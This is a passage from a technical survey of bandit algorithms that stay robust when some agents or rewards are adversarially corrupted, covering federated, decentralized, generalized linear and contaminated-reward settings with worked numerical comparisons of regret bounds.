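Here x is the arm's feature vector, and A is a matrix that sums up the features in the filed rounds. The square root is large if few of those rounds had features like x. The server then has three options:

- If some arm's width exceeds the level's precision, the team plays that arm, and the server files the round at this level.
- If every width is at most 1/√(MT), the team plays the arm with the highest upper confidence limit. The possible loss is now too small to matter.
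- Otherwise, the server rules out the arms whose upper limits are clearly too low, for this round only, and moves to the next level.

The error bound for the median requires independent rewards. The levels keep the rewards independent because the server decides whether to file a round at a given level from the features and the results of earlier levels, not from the rewards already filed at that level.

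Each honest agent's regret is again of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT). But the agents must report in every round instead of once per phase, they must all see the same feature vectors, and the adversaries must have no control over those vectors.

### The simulations

Mitra and colleagues tested both algorithms on synthetic data with 50 random arms in 5 dimensions. In the main attack, each adversarial agent made good arms look worse and bad arms look better by subtracting 5 from every reward above 60 percent of the best arm's average and adding 5 to every other reward.

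Experiments compared the robust phased algorithm with a non-robust version that used means instead of medians and made no allowance for adversaries in its width. The non-robust version did well when everyone was honest, but its regret grew linearly at α = 0.1. The robust algorithm's regret stayed sublinear and was close to what the non-robust version achieved without adversaries. At α = 0.1, the robust algorithm's regret fell as the number of agents rose from 20 to 80. With 100 agents, its regret rose as α went from 0.05 to 0.25 but remained sublinear, and at α = 0.1 cooperation was considerably better than working alone.

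In another attack, the adversaries all sent the same vector, chosen so that the mean of all M estimates was exactly −θ. A server that uses this mean then ranks the worst arm highest. The non-robust version failed, while the robust one again had sublinear regret.

The contextual algorithm gave similar results under the main attack. The theoretical bounds plotted for that test are 3√(dT) for an agent working alone and 17(α + 1/√M)√(dT) for a team member. With M = 100 agents and α = 0.1, the larger constant makes the team member's bound 3.4√(dT), slightly higher than the lone agent's, although the team did better in the simulation.

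Both attacks affect arms with similar rewards in similar ways, so they hardly change the ranking of the top few. Lowering the best arm while raising the second-best would have been a harder test of the confidence width. The simulations also don't include the methods that estimate θ, and a factor of √d would be only about 2.2 in 5 dimensions. Only the theory, therefore, supports using medians rather than whole-vector estimates.

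### Teams whose members see different options

Many papers call adversarial agents Byzantine, the standard term in distributed computing for components that may fail in arbitrary ways. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022) let each agent see its own set of options in every round, as the users of a recommendation system do. The sets for different agents come from the same distribution, which may change over time. Each agent summarizes the features of the options it chose and the rewards it received, and sends these summaries to a server, which combines them with a geometric median.

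The regret per agent is of order d · T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. In return, the method works without knowing α, as long as more than half of the agents are reliable throughout, even if the attacker strikes the others only some of the time. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that without communication the total regret can grow linearly with T in this model, because an agent's clean rounds count towards the regret even if an attack has spoiled its earlier data. If α is small and the algorithm has an upper bound on it, a variant based on medians of means brings the regret closer to √T.

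A high-dimensional estimator is clearly useful in some problems. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommendation system with S contexts, A actions and no features linking them. The honest users share the same preferences, and the goal is to find a policy within η of the best one for them, with as few interactions per user as possible.

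When there are few contexts, one-dimensional estimators are enough. The system divides the users into A groups, tries one action on each group, and takes a trimmed mean of the users' average rewards. With many contexts this fails, because a user rarely sees the same context twice and so has no repeated rewards to average. Instead, the system tries random actions and turns each user's rewards into a very noisy vector with one entry per context-action pair. A high-dimensional robust estimator then combines the users' vectors. Individual entries may still be inaccurate, but the policy's loss is an average over contexts, so it is enough to bound the length of the whole error vector.

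The method requires on the order of min(S, A) · α/η² interactions per user. With 1,000 contexts, 5 actions, α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, that is 2,500, compared with 50 million for a user who learns alone. However, the method needs around 850,000 users in this example. Kwon and colleagues also prove that each user needs at least about min(S, A) · α²/η² interactions, or 125 here, unless the number of users is more than polynomially large. All these figures leave out constant factors. Without adversaries, a constant number of interactions per user would be enough, given enough users.

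### Teams without a server

A central server may not exist, or the agents may not trust it. In a decentralized bandit, each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gave an algorithm for ordinary arms without features. With this algorithm, if there are at most f adversaries and each agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the network's total regret is lower than if the agents worked alone. The improvement is only a constant factor that doesn't grow with the size of the neighbourhood.

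Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, recovered most of the missing gain with a trimmed mean. At the end of each phase, an agent collects its neighbours' average rewards for an arm, ignores neighbours that report too few plays, discards equal numbers of the highest and lowest values, and averages the rest. Any false value that survives lies between two discarded honest values, so it can distort the average no more than honest noise could. The agents use only reports from direct neighbours, because an adversary could alter messages it relays.

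The leading term of the regret is of order

ln²T / ((1 − 2α) · v · Δ)

for each arm with gap Δ, where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood around the agent. The corresponding term for the 2023 algorithm is ln T/Δ. The new bound is better only if v exceeds ln T/(1 − 2α), which is about 18 for T = 50,000 and α = 0.2, before constants. In simulations on a small network with two adversaries, the new algorithm did better than the 2023 one, but a learner that ignored its neighbours did about as well. Hu and colleagues think the network may have been too small to show the advantage. There is also still a gap of about ln T between their bound and the best known lower bound, and the algorithm has to know α.

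Their algorithm also covers an adversary that can change the rewards of all agents by a limited total amount, called its budget. The algorithm never drops an arm permanently, so it can recover from a mistake, and the regret grows by an amount proportional to the budget. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had studied this kind of attack on agents with access to different arms. In that setting, the regret grows by the budget times the number of agents, divided by the number who can play the least accessible arm, because falsified data about a rarely played arm are harder to outweigh. With 100 agents and an arm that only 5 of them can play, the increase is 20 times the budget.

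### Agents with different problems

Mitra and colleagues assume that all honest agents have the same θ, and they leave the case where θ differs between agents as an open problem. Such differences limit cooperation even when everyone is honest. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) measures these differences by a number σ and finds that the full benefit of a team of M agents lasts for about d/(Mσ²) rounds. After about d/σ² rounds, each agent has enough data of its own that data from the others' slightly different problems adds little, and regret grows at the same rate as for agents working alone. For 100 agents with d = 100 and σ = 0.1, the full benefit lasts for about 100 rounds, and regret grows at the solo rate after about 10,000.

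When honest agents' rewards differ, liars are harder to detect because they can imitate an honest agent with unusual rewards. The 2022 paper *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* considers agents whose local rewards vary around a global average that the server tries to estimate. The server combines their reports with a median of means. If at most half of the agents are adversarial, the regret grows only logarithmically with T, but the paper measures it relative to an error margin that no method can avoid.

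Another approach is to learn which agents are similar. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023), users belong to unknown groups whose members have similar preferences, and corrupted users behave normally most of the time to avoid detection. The algorithm learns the groups from users' feedback, shares data within them, and tries to detect the corrupted users as it runs. The median-based methods keep regret low without identifying the liars, so they don't help an operator who wants to remove them.

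High-dimensional methods become important again when the goal is to estimate a full parameter vector for each agent rather than choose from a list of arms. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) studies this problem outside the bandit setting, with many related estimation tasks, some of which an adversary controls. Several common methods, including penalties that pull the tasks towards a shared centre and scores that flag outlying tasks, can have an error from contamination that is a factor of √d larger than necessary. The paper proposes a gradient method that uses filtering to avoid this. In a test on real data, this method was the most robust once some tasks were contaminated.

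## When must a bandit algorithm estimate the whole parameter vector robustly?

With linear rewards, a team can cope with lying members by taking one median per arm, without estimating θ. Many rewards are not linear. For example, a visitor to a website either clicks on a headline or doesn't, so the expected reward is a probability, but a linear function of the headline's features can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

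A generalized linear bandit avoids this by passing each arm's linear score ⟨θ, a⟩ through a fixed increasing function f, called the link function, so that arm a has expected reward f(⟨θ, a⟩). Logistic regression uses f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score of 0 into a click probability of 0.5 and a score of 1 into 0.73. For counts, such as the number of orders in an hour, a common choice is f(z) = e^z. The best arm is still the one with the highest score, but the team has to estimate the scores from rewards that depend on them through f.

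Mitra and colleagues extended their phased elimination algorithm to this problem. The team, server and adversaries are the same as before, and the rewards still have Gaussian noise of variance 1. The new algorithm does estimate θ, using the iteratively reweighted mean.

### Why the medians go wrong

The medians work in the linear case because each honest agent's prediction is Gaussian and centred on the true value. The prediction loses this property if the agent has to invert a nonlinear link function.

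Suppose f(z) = e^z and arm C's score is the sum of the scores of arms A and B, so C's expected reward is the product of theirs. A and B each have an expected reward of 1. Each honest agent plays each of A and B 11 times, which gives each average reward a standard deviation of 0.3, and predicts C's reward by multiplying the two averages. The median of these products is about 0.96 instead of 1. Increasing the number of honest agents from 400 to 40,000 reduces the sampling noise in the median from about 0.027 to a tenth of that, but the bias stays at about 0.04. A confidence width that shrinks with the number of agents therefore soon becomes too narrow to cover the bias.

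An agent may also see an average reward that no θ gives as an expected reward. With a logistic link f, expected rewards are always below 1, but if an arm's expected reward is 0.7, the average of ten noisy rewards exceeds 1 about 17 percent of the time.

### Combining first, inverting afterwards

Mitra and colleagues avoid the bias by having the server combine the agents' data before it undoes the link. As in the linear algorithm, the server decides at the start of a phase how many times, m_a, each agent should play arm a. Each agent then multiplies every reward by the description of the arm that produced it and sends the sum, Y, to the server. For an honest agent, Y is Gaussian with

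mean h(θ) = Σ m_a f(⟨θ, a⟩) a and covariance W = Σ m_a a aᵀ.

The link function f affects only the mean, because the noise is added after f is applied. The server chose the numbers of plays, so it knows W exactly. Multiplying Y by W^(−1/2) gives a vector with identity covariance.

The rescaling matters because the estimator's error bound depends on the largest variance in any direction. Suppose the plays carry 100 times as much information about one direction of θ as about another. Without rescaling, the bound on the error in the second direction would be ten times as large.

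The server now has M vectors, and the honest ones are independent draws from a single Gaussian with identity covariance. This is ordinary robust mean estimation with agents in the role of samples, so n = M and ε = α. The server runs the iteratively reweighted mean on the vectors. Its output X satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ_ℓ in phase ℓ,

‖X − W^(−1/2)h(θ)‖ ≤ C₁ · ( √((d + log(16/δ_ℓ))/M) + α√log(1/α) ).

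The 16 replaces the 4 in the bound of Dalalyan and Minasyan, because their δ stands for a quarter of the failure probability.

The adapted bound omits the original's factor of 1/(1 − 2α − √(α(1 − α))). A constant C₁ cannot replace this factor because it grows without limit as α approaches 0.28. The regret bound should include it too, although it makes little difference when α is small.

### From the summary to the rewards

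Next, the server solves h(θ̂) = W^(1/2)X to find the θ̂ that would have produced X. The accuracy of θ̂ depends on the slope of f, because where f is nearly flat, a small error in the reward corresponds to a large error in the score.

Let k₁ be a lower bound and k₂ an upper bound on the slope over all scores that can occur. If X is off by e, the estimated score of arm a is off by at most (e/k₁) · √(aᵀW⁻¹a). The square root is the standard deviation that one agent's prediction would have in the linear case, and the experimental design keeps it below ρ√(2M/log(1/δ_ℓ)), where ρ is the phase's target precision. Applying f again multiplies the error by at most k₂. After some rounding up, the confidence width is

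γ = 4C₁ · (k₂/k₁) · (√d + α√(M log(1/α))) · ρ.

Elimination then works as before, with f(⟨θ̂, a⟩) as the estimated reward of each arm.

For a logistic link with scores between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.197 and 0.25, so k₂/k₁ is 1.27. With scores between −5 and 5, which correspond to click probabilities from 0.7 to 99.3 percent, the ratio is about 38. The definitions of Mitra and colleagues also require k₂ to be at least 1, which would raise the first ratio from 1.27 to 5.1. Their proof uses k₂ only as an upper bound on the slope, so k₂ = 0.25 would suffice.

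The proof has a gap where the server solves for θ̂. It shows that the equation has at most one solution, but not that a solution exists. With a logistic link there may be none, because noise can push X to a value that no θ could produce. The server could instead choose the permitted θ̂ that comes closest to matching X. This at most doubles the error bound, though the estimate may be harder to compute.

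### How small the failure probability must be

The server uses the bound in every phase, so the failure probabilities add up. To keep the total below δ, Mitra and colleagues set δ_ℓ = δ/(10K²ℓ²), which leaves room for K arms and any number of phases. The estimator's bound requires δ_ℓ to be larger than 16e^(−M), and since there can't be more than T phases, it is enough that

M > log(160K²T²/δ).

With 50 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the requirement is at least 46 agents. This is stricter than necessary because a run of that length has only about ten phases, and counting phases instead of rounds lowers the requirement to 23. The allowance for K arms is also unnecessary in this step, since a bound on the whole error vector covers every arm at once.

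The computation is manageable. With M = 400, d = 10 and α = 0.05, the estimator needs four reweighting steps per phase, so the server solves about 40 semidefinite programs over a million rounds of play.

### The regret, factor by factor

The rest of the proof follows the linear case, and each honest agent's regret is of order

(k₂/k₁) · (α√log(1/α) + √(d/M)) · √(dT),

up to logarithmic factors. The table shows where each part comes from, for M = 400, d = 10, α = 0.05 and k₁ = k₂.

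| Factor | Source | Value | Linear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₂/k₁ | Undoing the link and applying it again | 1 | absent |
| α√log(1/α) | Corruption term of the iteratively reweighted mean | 0.087 | α = 0.05 |
| √(d/M) | Length of the noise vector after combining M agents | 0.158 | 1/√M = 0.05 |
| √(dT) | Regret of an agent working alone | same in both | √(dT) |

The two middle terms add up to 0.245, compared with 0.10 in the linear case. Each honest agent therefore has about a quarter of the regret it would have alone, instead of a tenth. The team would need about 55,000 agents to bring the factor down to 0.10.

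The logarithms omitted from these formulas reduce the difference. In the tenth phase of a run with 50 arms, δ_ℓ is 4 × 10⁻⁹ and log(1/δ_ℓ) is about 19, which is more than d. Before rounding and ignoring constants, the error bounds are 0.37 for the vector and 0.27 for the median. The extra √d matters much only when d is well above log(1/δ_ℓ).

More simply, the team can ignore the features and have the server take the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm separately. These averages are Gaussian and correctly centred whatever the link. This amounts to a linear bandit with K dimensions, so the regret is of order (α + 1/√M)√(KT). With 50 arms, that is 0.71√T, slightly better than the 0.77√T of the vector method. By these bounds, estimating θ gives lower regret in the example only with more than about 60 arms, or about 97 if the link is logistic and scores lie between −1 and 1. A curved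 link therefore justifies estimating the whole vector only when the arms greatly outnumber the dimensions.

These are comparisons between upper bounds. The simulations of Mitra and colleagues cover the linear and contextual algorithms but not this one.

### When agents are few

Dalalyan and Minasyan prove their high-probability bound assuming there are at least as many samples as dimensions, which here means M ≥ d. Mitra and colleagues don't repeat this condition, and their requirement on M doesn't imply it. In the example above, a team of 60 agents with d = 100 meets their requirement, but Dalalyan and Minasyan's theorem doesn't apply to it.

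The omission matters little in theory, because if M is less than d, then √(d/M) is greater than 1 and the regret bound is worse than the one for working alone. But in practice, a team that ran the algorithm anyway would be using a confidence width that nobody has proved valid.

The condition may become easier to meet as the run goes on. Once only 20 arms remain, their descriptions span at most 20 dimensions, and the server can restrict the problem to that subspace. Sixty agents are then enough, but the team must still complete the early phases safely.

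### What another problem would need

Little in this argument is specific to bandits. A server can import the same error bound into another learning problem if each participant can send it a vector and the following conditions hold:

- The honest vectors are independent and have the same mean, and the server can recover what it wants to know from that mean without magnifying errors too much.
- The server knows the covariance of the honest vectors, at least up to a constant multiple.
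- Each phase uses new data, in an amount fixed beforehand.
- The server has an upper bound on the share of adversarial participants, and this bound is below the estimator's limit (0.28 for the iteratively reweighted mean).

The first two conditions hold here because all agents have the same θ and follow the same schedule of plays. They fail in the setting of Jadbabaie and colleagues, where each agent chooses from its own set of options. The covariance then differs between agents, and the server would have to learn it from their reports, which may be false.

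Even with a common schedule, real clicks don't quite satisfy the second condition. A click is 0 or 1, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the unknown click probability. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) point out in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* that the variance of logistic and Poisson rewards depends on the unknown parameter. For scores between −1 and 1, the variance of a click ranges only from 0.197 to 0.25. By Oliveira and colleagues' result for approximately known covariances, this variation adds an error of order 0.05 at α = 0.05, about as much as the usual corruption term for rewards with so little noise. For Poisson counts with the same scores, the variance ranges from 0.37 to 2.7, and the added error is of order 0.34. The claim that the algorithm covers logistic regression is therefore correct about the shape of the curve,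 but the proof assumes Gaussian noise.

Each phase needs new data because elimination favours arms whose noise happened to be high. If the server reused the rewards that decided which arms survived, the honest summaries would no longer be centred on the true values. Discarding old rewards loses little data, because each phase is about four times as long as the one before, so all the earlier phases together hold only about a third as much data as the latest.

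The last condition limits the number of participants who lie but not the size of their lies. Kim and colleagues study a single learner whose adversary may alter any reward, provided the changes total at most a budget C. There is no group of independent participants to compare, so their algorithm gives less weight to rewards in directions with little data. Corruption adds a term of order d(1 + κ)C to the regret bound, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope. If the adversary changes 5 percent of a million rewards by 1 each, C is 50,000. With d = 10 and κ = 5.1, the added term is about 3 million, more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. However, the leading term of their bound depends on the slope at the best arm, while the bound of Mitra and colleagues contains the worst-case ratio k₂/k₁.

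### Is the extra √d necessary?

Without adversaries, a learner can avoid the extra √d factor in regret when the number of arms K is finite, even if the link function is nonlinear. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) bound the error in each arm's predicted reward directly, using the variance of that arm's rewards. According to *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022), this approach gives a single learner regret of order √(dT log K). With infinitely many arms, regret of order d√T is unavoidable in general.

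The finite-arm bounds take a long time to become useful, however. Besides √(dT), the early ones contain a term that grows at least as fast as d⁵, because they depend on how evenly the arms' features cover all directions. For d = 10, √(dT) overtakes d⁵ only after a billion rounds. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) reduces the additional term to order d^2.5, which √(dT) overtakes after 10,000 rounds. (These figures leave out the factors that depend on the slope, and the new bound has such a factor in its leading term.)

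Mitra and colleagues leave open whether their extra √d can be removed. With a nonlinear link function, the direction that matters for each arm depends on θ̂, which the adversaries can influence, so a sharper bound on the estimator's error in a fixed direction would not settle the question.

Medians might still work in the later phases. In the example with arms A, B and C, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of plays, while the noise is inversely proportional only to its square root. After 1,100 plays of A and B by each of 400 honest agents, the bias is about 0.0005 and the noise in the median is about 0.003. Since the last phases account for most of the regret, a server could perhaps estimate the whole vector early and switch to medians later. This would need a proof that also covers the adversaries' effect.

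No later work appears to have removed the factor for teams with adversarial members. Research since 2022 has mostly treated the two difficulties separately. Hu and colleagues allow adversarial agents but study arms without features. Kim and colleagues study nonlinear link functions with a single learner.

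## How much loss can no algorithm avoid?

In the linear bandit, the regret bound for an honest agent contains a term of order α√(dT), and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. Mitra and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They took the argument showing that two Gaussians can be made indistinguishable and applied it to an agent's entire history of rewards instead of a single sample.

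### Two bandits that look the same

Two bandit problems, A and B, each have two arms and Gaussian noise of variance 1. Arm 1 has the same average reward in both. Arm 2 is slightly worse than arm 1 in A and better by the same amount in B.

If an agent plays arm 2 in all T rounds, its T rewards form a single draw from a T-dimensional Gaussian. If arm 2's average reward differs by Δ between the two problems, the centres of the two Gaussians are Δ√T apart. As in the one-sample case, the adversary can hide the difference if the total variation distance between the Gaussians is α/(1 − α). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most half the distance between the centres. The centres can therefore be at least 2α apart, so Δ can be at least 2α/√T.

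Each agent is adversarial with probability α, independently of the others. An adversarial agent reports arm 1's rewards truthfully. For arm 2, it draws a record of T false rewards in advance from the distribution that fills in the difference between the two Gaussians, and reports the next entry whenever the server asks for a play of that arm. Any one agent's reports then have the same distribution in problem A as in problem B. Because the agents are independent, the joint distribution of all M agents' reports is also the same in both problems, for any M.

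The server therefore plays arm 2 equally often, on average, in both problems. Each play of arm 2 costs at least α/√T in problem A, and each play of arm 1 costs the same in problem B. Over T rounds the two regrets add up to at least α√T, so one of them is at least α√T/2. Mitra and colleagues use a more general inequality, which loses a factor of 4, and arrive at α√T/8. (Their theorem states a constant greater than 1, but the proof gives 1/8.)

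With α = 0.05 and a million rounds, arm 2's average reward needs to differ by only about 0.0001 between the problems. Each honest agent then has a regret of at least 6 in one of the problems by the published proof, or at least 25 by the direct count. An agent working alone would have a regret on the order of 1,000.

The theorem covers policies that give every agent the same arm in each round, as all the algorithms of Mitra and colleagues do. The result does not seem to depend on this restriction. An honest agent that chose its own arms could also use its own record as evidence, since it knows that record is genuine. But the distributions of that record in the two problems differ by only α/(1 − α) in total variation, about 0.05 here, so the agent could adapt its choices in only about 5 percent of the rounds.

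The lower bound also lets the number of adversaries vary around αM, while the upper bound assumes at most αM. This difference matters little for large teams.

Mitra and colleagues leave open whether the unavoidable term should be α√T or α√(dT). Their construction has only two unrelated arms, so it doesn't show how the loss depends on the dimension d. For d = 100, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

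### A single learner with a corrupted reward signal

Research on single learners often caps the total change an adversary can make to the rewards at a budget C. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple argument that regret of order C, the adversary's corruption budget, is unavoidable even if the learner knows C. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 1 and the other 0. The adversary subtracts 1 whenever the learner plays the better arm, until the budget runs out. The arms look identical for at least the first C rounds, so under one of the two possible arrangements, the learner picks the worse arm in at least half of those rounds and has regret of at least C/2. If the adversary can change 5 percent of a million rewards by 1 each, the unavoidable regret is at least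 25,000. Corrupting a constant fraction of the rounds therefore makes regret grow linearly with the number of rounds, T.

A team with 5 percent adversaries avoids this because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, the server receives clean information from the honest agents in every round. The same agents are also honest each time, so the server can treat an agent's whole record as one sample. The error an adversary can hide is proportional to the corruption fraction times the standard deviation of one sample. For the team, a sample is the average of T rewards, which has a standard deviation of 1/√T. A single learner's samples are individual rewards, whose standard deviation stays at 1 however long the run lasts. The loss per round is therefore of order α/√T for the team and ε for the single learner.

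The team would lose this protection if the agents sending false reports changed from round to round. If each report were false with probability 0.05, for example, every agent's record would be contaminated. The server would then face the same problem as a single learner with more data, and the extra data would not remove the corruption error.

### What a budget buys in a linear bandit

An adversary with budget C can cause more regret in d dimensions. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that regret of order dC is unavoidable with d arms whose rewards give no information about one another. If the adversary sees which arm the learner has played, it needs to corrupt the reward only when that arm is the best one. The learner must then play an arm about C times before ruling it out, and doing this for half of the arms takes about dC/2 rounds.

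Their own algorithm uses phased elimination with a wider confidence width. If the learner plays an arm m times in a phase, a corruption budget of C can change the arm's average by at most C/m, and the extra width allows for this kind of error. The extra width halves as the phases double in length, so it adds about the same regret in every phase, and the total is proportional to C log T. Each phase uses only its own rewards, so corruption in earlier phases does not affect later estimates. For K arms, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C, up to logarithmic factors. A 2022 algorithm reduced the corruption term to the optimal dC by giving less weight to rewards from poorly explored directions.

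An adversary does less damage if it must commit to its corruption before the learner draws an arm. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call this weak corruption, and use strong corruption for the case where the adversary sees the arm first. Under weak corruption, the budget, written C∞, counts the largest change planned for any arm, even if the learner plays a different one. The adversary therefore can't save its budget for rounds when the learner plays the best arm. They showed that the best possible regret is of order d√T + √d·C∞ under weak corruption and d√T + dC under strong corruption.

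The learner has to randomize to benefit from weak corruption. If it follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can predict its next arm and corrupt the reward only when that arm is the best one, which brings the loss back to order dC∞. Liu and colleagues therefore draw each arm at random from the optimal design, whereas earlier elimination algorithms fixed the number of plays of each arm in advance. This change reduces the corruption term by a factor of √d.

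In an adversarial linear bandit, the parameter vector θ may change every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed arm. Corruption is a separate problem because the false part of a reward can depend on the arm played and need not be linear in the arm's feature vector. Algorithms for this setting typically divide each observed reward by the probability of playing that arm. If the probability was 0.01, one unit of corruption adds 100 units to the estimate, and a strong adversary can wait for such rounds to corrupt the reward.

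Liu and colleagues avoided this, but with a larger leading term, √(d³T). Di and Gu removed the excess in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026). Their algorithm gives each arm a radius, a number that never decreases and controls how far a corrupted reward can shift the estimates. A matching term in the rule for choosing arms cancels the remaining bias. With K arms, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC.

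The table compares these rates for d = 10, K = 50, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors other than log K.

| Result | Parameter vector | Adversary | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | fixed | strong | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C | 38,000 |
| Algorithm from 2022 | fixed | strong | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | fixed | weak | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,000 |
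| Liu and colleagues | changing | strong | √(d³T) + dC | 42,000 |
| Di and Gu | changing | strong | √(dT log K) + dC | 16,000 |

For general sets of arms, which may be infinite, Di and Gu obtain the rate d√T + dC by covering the set with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so this version isn't practical. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same rate is still an open problem.

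Each unit of corruption adds more regret when the noise is heavy-tailed. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) assumes only that the noise has a bounded p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2. For a known corruption budget C of at least 1, its algorithm has regret of order d·T^(1/p) + d·T^((2−p)/(2p))·C. When the variance is finite (p = 2), this is the familiar d√T + dC. With p = 1.5 and a million rounds, both terms are ten times as large as they are with p = 2. The algorithm does a constant amount of work per round, while an earlier method, which required finite variance, refit all past data every round.

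### Random corruption of unlimited size

A budget describes some errors poorly because nobody can say in advance how large they might be. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting the dead mites by hand. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, its standard deviation would be 10, but field data showed a standard deviation above 200. Miscounts may explain part of the excess.

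Basu and colleagues therefore assume Huber contamination of the rewards. They measure regret on the uncorrupted rewards, since the beekeeper cares how many mites died, not how many were recorded. This choice hardly matters when corruption has a budget C, because using the corrupted rewards instead changes the regret by at most order C. With unlimited corruption, the observed rewards may not have a finite mean, so regret based on them could be meaningless.

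For Gaussian arms with variance 1, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, determined when a learner can still do well. Its regret can grow only logarithmically with T if the best arm leads every other arm by more than

2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. This is the largest gap that Huber contamination can hide between two Gaussians, 0.13 at ε = 0.05. With a gap of 0.13 and a million rounds, the learner then loses about 65,000 in at least one of the two possible arrangements, compared with 25 for a member of a large team in the earlier construction.

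Above the threshold, the learner can identify the better arm, but slowly if the gap is only just above it. Over T rounds, it must play the worse arm about ln T divided by D times, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closest corrupted versions of the two arms. This divergence measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart. Over a million rounds at ε = 0.05, a gap of 0.5 requires about 300 plays of the worse arm, compared with 110 on clean data. A gap of 0.2 requires nearly 10,000, compared with 690.

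CRIMED, the paper's algorithm, reaches this lower bound as T grows, for any ε below one half. It estimates each arm's reward by the median and plays the arm with the smallest index, which rises with the number of times the arm has been played and with the evidence that it is worse. The algorithm must also play every arm a minimum number of times, but Agrawal and colleagues think this requirement is needed only for the proof. In their simulations, a version without it had lower regret.

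If the rewards are only assumed to have finite variance σ², the corruption also makes arms harder to tell apart. A lower bound by Basu and colleagues replaces the gap Δ with Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ when the gap is small relative to the noise. At σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.09, so the required number of plays grows roughly fivefold. Their algorithm uses Huber's estimator and achieves logarithmic regret when the gaps are large enough.

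### Arbitrary contexts

In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) study contextual bandits in which an adversary chooses the contexts in response to everything that has happened so far. The learner picks one of K actions. Then, with probability ε, it sees a value the adversary chooses; otherwise, it sees the true loss plus noise.

Two features of the performance measure make a positive result possible. It counts the true loss in every round, including corrupted rounds, so a false report of a billion doesn't by itself add a billion to the regret. It also counts only the contexts that occur. If a direction never appears in them, the learner can't estimate that part of the parameter vector but doesn't need to. Earlier methods for robust regression generally assumed that the contexts were well spread out.

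The regret is of order

σε√(K log(1/ε)) · T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It is linear in T because each round may present the same context. Predicting the loss is then the same as estimating a Gaussian mean from contaminated samples, where an error of order εσ is unavoidable however long the run. Standard adversarial bandits do allow sublinear regret, but there the regret counts whatever rewards the adversary sets, so low regret gives no assurance about the uncorrupted ones.

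The leading term in the method's bound does not grow with R, the range of the true losses, as previous bounds for this problem did. R can be far larger than σ. A robot arm, for example, may need much more torque for some actions than for others, although the outcome of each action is quite predictable. Chen and colleagues also prove that regression with any convex loss function, including Huber's, can have an average squared error of order ε³Rσ. The slower-growing terms in their own bound still depend on R, so when R is large the advantage may take many rounds to appear.

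Their regression method alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a linear predictor to the data by weighted least squares.
2. Choose new weights that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible, subject to a constraint. In every direction, the weighted contexts must keep nearly a 1 − ε share of the original second moment.

The constraint stops the algorithm from discarding rare but informative contexts just because the current predictor fits them badly. The clean rounds satisfy this constraint with high probability because the coin picks the corrupted rounds at random. This method works for ε below one third, and a slower one based on sum-of-squares programming works for any ε below one half.

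During play, the learner keeps its current predictor until a robust fit to the latest block of data differs clearly from it. The learner then rules out a region of possible predictors, which can happen only a limited number of times. A known reduction converts a total squared prediction error of S into bandit regret of order √(KTS). Here S is of order σ²ε² log(1/ε) · T, which gives the bound above.

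Chen and colleagues' bound depends on the corrupted rounds being chosen at random. Suppose that 95 percent of the contexts are 0 and 5 percent are 1, and that the unknown parameter is either 100 or −100. Its sign affects only the rounds with context 1, and an adversary who may pick 5 percent of the rounds can corrupt exactly those. No method can then avoid an average squared error of order εR², which is 500 for ε = 0.05 and R = 100. If the rounds are instead chosen at random and the noise has variance 1, the leading term of the bound is 0.0075, before constants. The large error is also unavoidable if the rounds are random but the adversary can change the contexts, because it can turn zeros into ones and attach false losses to them.

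## What if the fraction of corrupted data is unknown?

Most of the algorithms described above take the corruption fraction ε as an input, although people who work with corrupted data rarely know it. An algorithm can estimate the mean almost as accurately without knowing ε as with it, but it can't determine how accurate the estimate is. A bandit algorithm needs that information before it can safely drop an arm.

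### Estimating the mean without ε

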